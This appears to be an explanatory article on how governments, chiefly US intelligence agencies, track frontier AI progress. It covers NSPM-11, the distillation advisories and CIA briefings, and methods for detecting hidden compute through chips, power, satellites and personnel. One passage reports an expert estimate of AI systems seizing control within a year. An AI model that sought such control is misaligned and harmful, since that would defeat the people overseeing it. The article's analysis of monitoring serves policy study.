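# Intelligence Monitoring of Frontier AI and Government Options if Transformative AI Were Judged Imminent

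## What governments would be watching for

Transformative AI usually means AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution", a definition that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, gave in 2016. Such AI would transform the economy, science and military power. A government that believed it was a year or two away, at home or in a rival country, would face decisions about companies, secrets and weapons that would be hard to reverse. Whether the government could form that belief in time and on good grounds would depend largely on its intelligence work, and what it could then do would depend on law and policy.

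Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, so an observer could apply the definition with confidence only after those consequences had occurred. In practice, governments that want advance notice have to watch the abilities of the most capable models and how fast those abilities grow.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company trains one by using software to adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on text and practice tasks. Training and running a model both require compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Anyone who obtains the weights and has enough compute can run a copy.

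Helen Toner of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and emerging technology, told a congressional subcommittee in 2025 that the leading companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. They then planned to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Both terms describe what a machine can do, while "transformative AI" describes its effect on the world, so people can agree about a model's abilities and still disagree about how much those abilities will change the world.

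Internal deployment is the use of a model within the company that developed it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, argues that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. If so, a government that studies only released models will be studying systems less advanced than those the companies are already using.

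### Why capability is harder to count than missiles

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's arsenals with "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites, signal interception and other remote sensing. Missile silos suited this method because they are large, fixed and slow to build, and because two missiles of the same type can do roughly the same damage.

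A model is a computer file, so satellites can photograph only the data centre that holds it. An analyst can estimate the compute inside, but compute is only one input to a model's abilities. Two developers with equal numbers of chips can produce models of very different ability if one has better methods. The same model can also do more when its owner gives it better tools or more time to work on a problem. Even the developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do.

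Capability tests can give differing results, and they can become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of each of four capability measures and checked which curve best predicted held-back data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration and one did not, so an analyst's answer would have depended somewhat on the measure used. A test also stops distinguishing between the leading models once they get nearly everything right. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

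When a company releases a model, thousands of outsiders probe it and publish what they find. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces no such signals, and that governments generally lack basic visibility into it. The paper contrasts this with medicine, where a drug company must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, so the regulator knows about a drug well before any patient can buy it.

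### From collection to decision

The intelligence community is the set of agencies a government uses to gather and analyse secret information. The American one has 18 members, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Its public guide, *How the IC Works*, describes a six-step cycle. In planning, the president and other policymakers set priorities. Agencies then collect information and process it by decoding, translating and sorting it. Analysts weigh the results and write assessments, which go to decision-makers in the dissemination step. The best-known product is the President's Daily Brief. Evaluation is listed last but happens throughout the cycle, as readers say what was useful and ask for more.

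Collection comes in several kinds, and each would offer a different view of an AI project:

- Human sources are people who pass on what they know, such as an engineer who has seen a new model's test results.
- Signals intelligence is the interception of communications between people or between machines.
- Satellite imagery shows physical things, including data centres under construction and the power lines that feed them.
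- Cyber access means entering a target's computers to read files or watch work in progress. The American guide does not list it as a separate type, though it could come closest to the model itself.
- Open sources are whatever anyone may read or buy: research papers, job advertisements, company filings, commercial databases.

The guide adds measurement and signature intelligence, the use of scientific instruments to pick out the distinctive physical characteristics of a target.

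Strategic warning is an intelligence judgement, given early enough to act on, that a major threat or change is coming. It depends on every step of the intelligence cycle. If policymakers never make AI research a priority, agencies will have few sources in place when they need them. If analysts lack the technical background, they may overlook a decisive document among thousands of unimportant ones. Even a correct assessment is useless if policymakers don't believe it or receive it after they have made the decision.

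The guide describes analysts as warning, when appropriate, about "possible developments abroad". But many of the most capable AI models come from American companies, so the development the United States most needs to be warned about might happen inside the country, for example in San Francisco.

### Three judgements that "imminent" can cover

The claim that transformative AI is imminent could mean any of three things. The evidence for each comes from a different source, and one can be true while the others are false.

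**A rival is ahead.** Judging this requires knowledge of both sides' best models, including those deployed internally. Public releases can make a rival look further ahead or further behind than it is, since one developer may release a model immediately while another holds one back for months. A rival's lead is also weak evidence that it is close to transformative AI. It could lead when transformative AI is still decades away, or trail by six months when it is a year away.

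**A domestic company is close.** The evidence is on the company's servers, where the government's own laws apply. CSET's Toner told Congress that the government had a critical national security interest in understanding and monitoring what leading American AI companies were building. She said it had an equal interest in protecting their trade secrets and could do both at once.

Even specialists with access that few governments have may be unable to determine whether an AI model has crossed a warning threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a risk report. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, then read the private version and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models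 of 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set itself.

Governments would watch for signs that AI was about to speed up its own development. If AI does a growing share of AI research, each model can help build a better successor sooner, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. A government that concluded this loop was starting would have to assume that its estimates of who was ahead, and by how much, could go out of date within months.

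The best public evidence on this also comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that much of the gain came from AI itself. METR also found no obvious bottleneck ahead. On this account, counting chips would not have revealed what caused the doubling, which makes it a less reliable way to follow AI progress.

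The estimate is uncertain, however. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

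### Forecasts in late 2026

What an official made of all this in November 2026 would have depended heavily on whom the official read.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, responded to METR within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings implied AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. On 10 November, all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if no one deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before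 2028 at 35% to 65%. They also expected that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps its weights, in which case an American lead might not last long.

Others close to the field were nearly as alarmed. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback, thought the chance of AI systems seizing control in the next twelve months was closer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought a superhuman AI researcher was somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. By 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, had told readers of the defence publication Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

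Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day as the AI Futures forecast. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend less on the models' abilities than on how slowly people and organisations change. They also doubt that the self-improvement loop is as near as it looks. Most tests of it use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and they see a widening gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

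Much of the disagreement is over how much that gap matters. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it extended to messier ones. The short forecasts look reasonable if skill at checkable problems carries over to choosing research directions and judging ambiguous results. Otherwise, progress could stall where people still have to make those judgements. The separate point about slow institutions is more reassuring about hospitals and law firms than about a cyber command, which may be able to use a new tool with far less change in the rest of society.

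Larger surveys give much later dates, though the comparison is not fair. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, if it came, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, gave 2047. The institute ran the survey in April and May 2026, before METR's autumn findings. It also defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

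Forecasters who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, which gives some support to Kapoor and colleagues' side of the argument. An earlier review, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, concluded that no group's forecasts were reliable enough to rule AGI soon in or out. In late 2026, an official could fairly have called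 transformative AI within two years a serious possibility, but the evidence did not justify stating it as a fact.

### The range of responses

A government that judged transformative AI imminent would have several broad options. It could leave AI in private hands and request or require access, testing and better security. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 already has the NSA's director designate models with advanced cyber capabilities. Some writers use the term "soft nationalisation" for controls so extensive that officials direct much of a company's work while its shareholders still own it. Nationalisation proper transfers a company or its key assets to the state, and some proposals would merge the leading developers into a single national project. A government could instead slow or halt frontier development, alone or by agreement with other states. It could also use export controls,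 threats, sabotage or, at the extreme, force against foreign projects.

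## What intelligence services are known to be doing about AI

American intelligence agencies track AI progress abroad. A presidential order made this a priority in June 2026, and by December the CIA was briefing American companies on China's AI work. The agencies have said far less publicly about how close any foreign developer is to more powerful AI.

Intelligence agencies do three kinds of AI work that are easy to confuse. They track what foreign developers can do, which is the work that could give strategic warning of transformative AI. They protect domestic companies from foreign spies and thieves. They also use AI to sort and analyse what they collect, but giving every analyst the best American model would not necessarily tell an agency anything about an unreleased Chinese one.

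### The order to track foreign AI

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is mostly about getting AI into the hands of soldiers and intelligence officers. But section 4(e) requires the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American security or competitiveness.

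Section 4(e) covers the whole "AI technology stack" (chips, servers, cloud services, data, models, security measures and finished applications) as well as foreign AI policies. It doesn't rank models above the rest, so the agencies could collect a great deal under this order without learning what a rival's best unreleased model can do.

Section 4(e) sets no deadline either. Most of the neighbouring paragraphs give officials 90 or 120 days to produce something, such as a faster purchasing process or a plan for secure computing centres. The only product section 4(e) mentions is a strategy from the Secretary of State for working with allies and sharing the findings with them where appropriate. In the published text, Trump did not ask for an estimate of when a foreign project might reach a particular level of ability. The order to track AI applies only to foreign technology, so it also leaves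 out American companies.

NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Biden publicly gave the agencies a different task, which was to look for people trying to steal from American laboratories rather than to measure foreign ones. He told the National Security Council staff and the Director's office to review the government's intelligence priorities within 90 days, so that agencies would get better at identifying foreign intelligence threats to America's AI and chip industries. The nearest thing to an international comparison was a study he assigned to his economic advisers, covering the market for AI workers at home and overseas and the competitive advantages of American AI companies.

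| Activity | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking foreign AI | No direct public order to intelligence agencies | Section 4(e): make collection and analysis a priority |
| Protecting American AI | Review intelligence priorities; list weak points in the AI supply chain | Form security partnerships with willing companies, including against distillation |
| Using AI | Adopt AI under detailed rules on prohibited and "high-impact" uses | Buy the best models quickly from several suppliers; build secure computing centres |

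The change may be smaller than it appears from the public texts. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex that covered, among other things, countering adversaries' use of AI, and the annex may have contained an order much like section 4(e). Trump's memorandum also called for a classified annex, due within 90 days. The agencies may already have been doing this work in 2024, and the government may only have become willing to publish the instruction in 2026.

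Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the new memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, found "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect national security agencies. However, Biden required the Director's office to send the president an account of its AI work every year for at least five years, with reports from the CIA, the NSA and two other agencies attached in full. The published part of NSPM-11 has no equivalent requirement, so a president might have to ask whether the agencies had become better at following foreign AI.

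### What the agencies have said about rivals

On 18 March 2026, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard gave the Senate Intelligence Committee the annual assessment of threats to the United States. She said that China was "the most capable competitor" in AI and aimed to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030 (Gabbard, 2026). She also said that AI had influenced targeting in recent wars and would probably accelerate cyber threats, and that humans had to remain in control of it.

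The 2026 US Annual Threat Assessment called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). It attributed China's spread of AI to a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and foreign partnerships. AI featured much less in the 2024 and 2025 editions. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) interprets the new edition as a structural shift in which American agencies treat AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power.

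The agencies were paying more attention to AI, but Gabbard was much less precise about it than about older threats. She told the senators that the number of missiles threatening the United States would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and that al-Qaeda probably had between 15,000 and 28,000 members. The one date she gave for AI, 2030, was China's own target. She did not predict whether China would meet it, estimate the size of the American lead, or mention AGI or superintelligence. The agencies may have kept such estimates secret, or they may have been unable to agree on any.

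The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with one another. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both hacking and the defence against it. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

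The statement is only about cyber risk, though that sentence could be mistaken for strategic warning of transformative AI. The signatories addressed the statement to business leaders, and most of their advice was ordinary: install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse for a breach. They named no rival country and gave no evidence for the timeline.

Unnamed officials told Axios that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). According to the article, those models had come closer to the American ones faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated.

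The Japanese example is weak evidence of a rival catching up. Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra switches between publicly available models and uses American companies' work as a component, so it does not show that a Japanese company could train a frontier model. The Chinese example is stronger. On a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 openly, so anyone could test how good it was without secret intelligence.

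American politicians have disagreed about the size of the US lead over China in AI. Trump told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot". Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, responded to the Five Eyes warning by saying that China was "months, if not now weeks," from matching American frontier AI. CyberScoop reported that he based this estimate on roundtables, briefings and hearings with industry leaders, who have an interest in how the government sees the race.

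Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer, told Axios that China was quite possibly keeping very good models private.

### Protecting American companies

The agencies have been much more specific about theft. Their main complaint in 2026 was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of the other model's abilities. A developer can do this without breaking into a computer, by opening accounts with an American company and collecting its model's answers to a very large number of questions.

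In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its Claude models. In April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He wrote that most of the entities responsible were based in China. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Kratsios said the administration planned to share intelligence on the campaigns, including the tactics used, with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

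The White House made this a standing task in NSPM-11. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with companies that wanted help. The agencies could share threat intelligence, help vet staff, run joint exercises that involve attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, and improve the security of data centres.

The NSA (2026) then issued a formal advisory on 8 September with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reported that the targets included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

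The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They also judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

These claims need different kinds of evidence. An American company can count the queries its customers send, although false names make those customers harder to identify. Showing that distillation is the core of a Chinese company's strategy requires knowing what else the company does. The volume alone does not prove it, because developers train large models on trillions of tokens and billions of tokens would be a small share, though a model can learn much more from a stronger model's answers than from ordinary web pages.

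If the agencies are right about the strategy, the advisory is also evidence about who is ahead. A developer that depends on copying needs a better model to copy, so it would struggle to take the lead by copying alone. It would also lose ground if American companies blocked its accounts or kept their best models for internal use. Kratsios drew a similarly reassuring conclusion in April, arguing that models built on "such fragile foundations" might prove unreliable. But a company that catches up cheaply can spend the savings on its own research, so copying in 2025 is weak evidence that it will still be behind in 2027.

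### The CIA's briefings to AI companies

Kratsios had promised companies intelligence about attacks on their own models, but the CIA appears to have gone further. On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence and analysis with leading American AI companies to help them keep their lead over China. According to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026), the briefings concerned "China's AI work".

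The Post wrote that the briefings appeared to break with American spy agencies' long-standing policy of not giving private American companies foreign trade secrets for competitive economic advantage. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 set a related limit on signals intelligence. It allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage.

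Whether the CIA has broken the rule depends on what it told the companies. Warning a company that a Chinese group is trying to steal its model weights is ordinary protective work, and NSPM-11 expressly provides for sharing threat intelligence. Explaining how a Chinese developer cut its training costs would hand over a trade secret. A general judgement that Chinese developers are six months behind would fall between the two, because it would reveal no one's methods but could help a company decide how much to spend and when to release a model.

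The case for dropping the rule is that it assumes commercial and national advantage can be separated, which is hard to do in AI. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a large customer for a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". If the country's security depends on a few companies staying ahead, helping them do so arguably serves national security. The agencies could also benefit, because a researcher who trains frontier models may recognize the importance of a detail in a report from China that an analyst without that experience would miss.

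There are also good reasons to keep the rule. It supports a distinction that the United States has long pressed on China, between spying for national security and stealing to benefit companies. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. American officials will find it harder to condemn Chinese companies for copying Claude if the CIA is passing Chinese methods to Anthropic or its competitors. The CIA must also choose whom to brief, which could help the largest companies against smaller American ones. Every briefing also gives foreign spies another place to look for the CIA's sources.

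Secret briefings could also distort the debate about how near transformative AI is. A company told that China is close has a reason to move faster and oppose regulation, and its executives can hint at intelligence that outsiders cannot check. If officials then rely on those executives to assess the race, they could hear the CIA's judgement repeated and mistake it for independent confirmation.

The rule is probably too strict when applied to a general estimate of how advanced Chinese frontier AI is, which companies could use to plan their security as well as their products. The argument for sharing actual methods is weaker, because the commercial benefit is direct and the damage to the American position on theft would be hard to undo.

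### Using AI for intelligence work

The largest sum in the public record is for the agencies' own use of AI. By late May 2026, the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for the advanced chips that spy agencies need to run the latest models, according to current and former officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People in the White House and Congress worried that a chip shortage was making the agencies slow to test and deploy AI for espionage.

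NSPM-11 addresses the same problem. It orders faster purchasing to close the gap between the models available to national security staff and the sometimes better ones available to the public. The memorandum also orders a plan for secure computing centres and a site for testing AI on national security tasks.

Some of this would help with tracking. A good model lets an analyst get through far more Chinese research papers and job advertisements. The NSA's tests of American models should give it a baseline for comparing foreign ones. The White House also ordered staff training on what frontier AI can and cannot do, and a reserve of outside experts the government could call on. Both could make analysts less likely to overlook an important document.

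The $9 billion is a poor measure of how closely the agencies watch foreign AI, because they can use the same chips to analyse missile tests, terrorist networks or anything else they follow. There is no comparable public figure for tracking foreign AI.

### British and Chinese services

Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, signed the Five Eyes statement for Britain. The centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so his signature commits part of British intelligence to the claim that frontier AI would transform cyber risk within months. It does not show whether GCHQ or MI6, the foreign intelligence service, has its own estimate of China's progress. Britain probably sees some of the American work, since the two countries routinely share intelligence and NSPM-11 provides for sharing findings with allies.

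Most public evidence about China comes from the American government and concerns theft. In 2024 the Biden White House judged that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security. It said such competitors had previously used research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking to acquire American science. That year the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios's April report.

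Neither the Google case nor the distillation advisory describes activity by a Chinese intelligence service. The prosecutors alleged that the engineer shared the secrets with companies, and the advisory judged that Beijing was likely aware of the distillation but did not claim that Beijing directed it. Neither source shows how Chinese agencies estimate American progress. Chinese agencies can test released models like any other customer, but they would need a source inside a company or access to its computers to learn about internal deployment.

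### What remains secret

The US government has not published the classified annexes to either memorandum. Public accounts of the CIA's briefings do not identify the companies or describe what the companies were told. The forecast that Chinese and Japanese models reportedly exceeded is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how large the error was or whether the agencies have since corrected it.

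The public also does not know whether any American agency has a source inside a leading Chinese developer. A government with such a source would hide it carefully, so official silence is very little evidence either way. The order in section 4(e) is almost as ambiguous, since a president might give it because the agencies were doing well or because they knew too little. The CIA briefings are better evidence that the agencies know something of value, because companies that employ leading AI researchers would gain little from a summary of published papers.

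Gabbard's testimony and the Five Eyes statement also leave open what would lead the agencies to tell a president that transformative AI was imminent. The agencies may have a list of warning signs, such as a Chinese laboratory suddenly ceasing to publish or its unreleased models rapidly improving, but if so, they have not made it public.

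## The case that a foreign project could be seen coming

A large AI project would give intelligence agencies plenty to look for. It needs an enormous number of specialised chips, as much electricity as a city's homes use, cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and hundreds of skilled people with friends, rivals and former employers. A foreign government might hide any one of these, but optimists argue that it would struggle to hide all of them for as long as the project lasted.

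Finding a project is easier than learning how good its models are. To learn that, an agency would usually need a person inside the project or access to its communications.

### Studies of how to check an AI treaty

The most detailed public work on these signs is research on how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assumed that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They rated the feasibility of each method of detecting cheating and estimated how long a government would need to design and deploy it. A "High" rating means they knew of no major technological hurdle.

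*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 18 expert interviews, sorts the main verification options into six largely independent layers. Three depend on equipment built into the chips or attached to them, so the country that owns the chips has to cooperate. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the ordinary work of national intelligence agencies. Intelligence work is the only layer a government could readily use without the other side's help. The paper says it has ample precedent but unclear effectiveness. It treats satellite images and open sources as supplements, because a determined state could get round them.

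The table gives Scher and Thiergart's ratings for the methods closest to intelligence work, with limits drawn from both studies.

| Method | Rating and time to set up | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary satellite images | High, under a year | Unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others |
| Infrared satellite images | High, under a year | A determined state could get round them |
| Human sources | High, under a year | A small, closely watched team may not leak |
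| Financial intelligence | High, under a year | A state can forge documents |
| Tracking key specialists | High, under a year | AI may reduce the number of people a project needs |

Scher and Thiergart's ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they had low confidence in most of them. A "high" rating describes how readily a government could set up a method, not how likely the method would be to catch anyone.

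Both studies assume an agreement. Without one, an intelligence agency would have no inspectors to count chips and no registry to consult. But a government that has not promised to limit AI has less reason to hide its data centres. According to George Washington University, a report by the company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, found that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024. With so many sites known, much of the work would be finding out which ones held the best chips and what they were for.

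### Chips and smuggling

The first trace of a project would probably be its chip orders, because so few companies can fill them. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. A government on good terms with these companies can learn roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them. A country could try to build its own supply chain in secret, but Scher and Thiergart thought this would be very difficult.

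Outsiders have already traced most of the world's supply of AI chips without secret sources. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would put a rough, though high, upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

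Investigators can uncover a lot of chip smuggling but can also miss a lot of it. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, so smugglers take some there illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated with 90% confidence that they had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

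Indictments and investigative reporting accounted for nearly 300,000 of these chips. If the median estimate of 660,000 is right, public evidence has exposed a little under half of the trade. An intelligence service that can also read smugglers' messages and follow their payments should be able to detect more. But it could know that chips are missing without knowing which building they are in, and 660,000 would be enough for several large projects.

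Chips also break, and their owners want to repair or resell them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes watching repair businesses, informal resellers, and smuggling networks, since any of them could lead to an unmonitored cluster.

### Power and construction

Consider a project with 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the work of training a model. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) puts the load of 20,000 chips at about 30 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) for each chip with its share of the other equipment. The whole project would then need:

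100,000 × 1.5 kW = 150,000 kW = 150 MW

Scher and Thiergart give a slightly lower figure, about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. They also equate 6 MW with the demand of about 5,500 American homes, or about 1.1 kW per home. At that rate, a town of 10,000 homes would draw about 11 MW on average. The project would draw nearly 14 times as much, day and night.

A developer cannot get that much power from an ordinary local supply. It needs high-voltage lines and substations, or its own generators, and it has to build most of this in the open. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI finds such sites in the United States with land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial images of cooling equipment. Elon Musk's company xAI made the unusual choice to start powering its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with turbines across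 the state line in Mississippi, and the public tracker still recorded them.

A foreign project might leave far fewer documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on permits and company publications alone and recommends satellite images as an independent check. Epoch AI's catalogue of located sites covers only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, partly because it is intentionally limited to large facilities that the public record can confirm.

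Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because its demand is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same flat pattern. To see the records, an outside agency would need the foreign utility's cooperation or a way into its computers. A state could also generate the power itself, off the public grid.

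### Heat and cooling seen from above

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A 150 MW project has to remove about 150 MW of heat continuously, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a much smaller site, with 10,000 H100-equivalents and a load of about 10 MW. The computers would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but cooling them would take rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is a strong hint that it houses a data centre.

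The researcher Joshua Clymer tested the idea with software that looks for data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every site above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones. If the 100,000-accelerator project were built on a single site, its power capacity would be 15 times that threshold.

This is a single study, and it used public images, so an intelligence agency may be able to find smaller sites. It also provides little evidence about a government that is trying to hide its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judged that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they couldn't rule it out.

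Infrared images could add evidence that a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling systems run continuously. States already have ways to detect the excavation of underground sites, though these may not distinguish a data centre from a bunker. Satellites can also pass over a country without its permission, whereas a government can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace.

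### Researchers, informers and intercepted messages

Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. An agency could follow many of them through their papers, conference talks and job changes. If twenty people who specialize in training large models left different employers in the same spring and stopped publishing, an analyst would want to know where they had gone.

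This method has worked before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb in secret. In AI, recruitment could reveal as much as a halt in publishing. The Strider report found a large increase in the Chinese government's recruitment of AI scientists in the United States.

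The researchers are also only part of the workforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points to data centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' own publications and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Anyone in this workforce could defect, sell information or let something slip, including an employee who thought the project was dangerous.

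AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project. It notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, all of whom had FBI background checks. The Soviet Union still had spies inside, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

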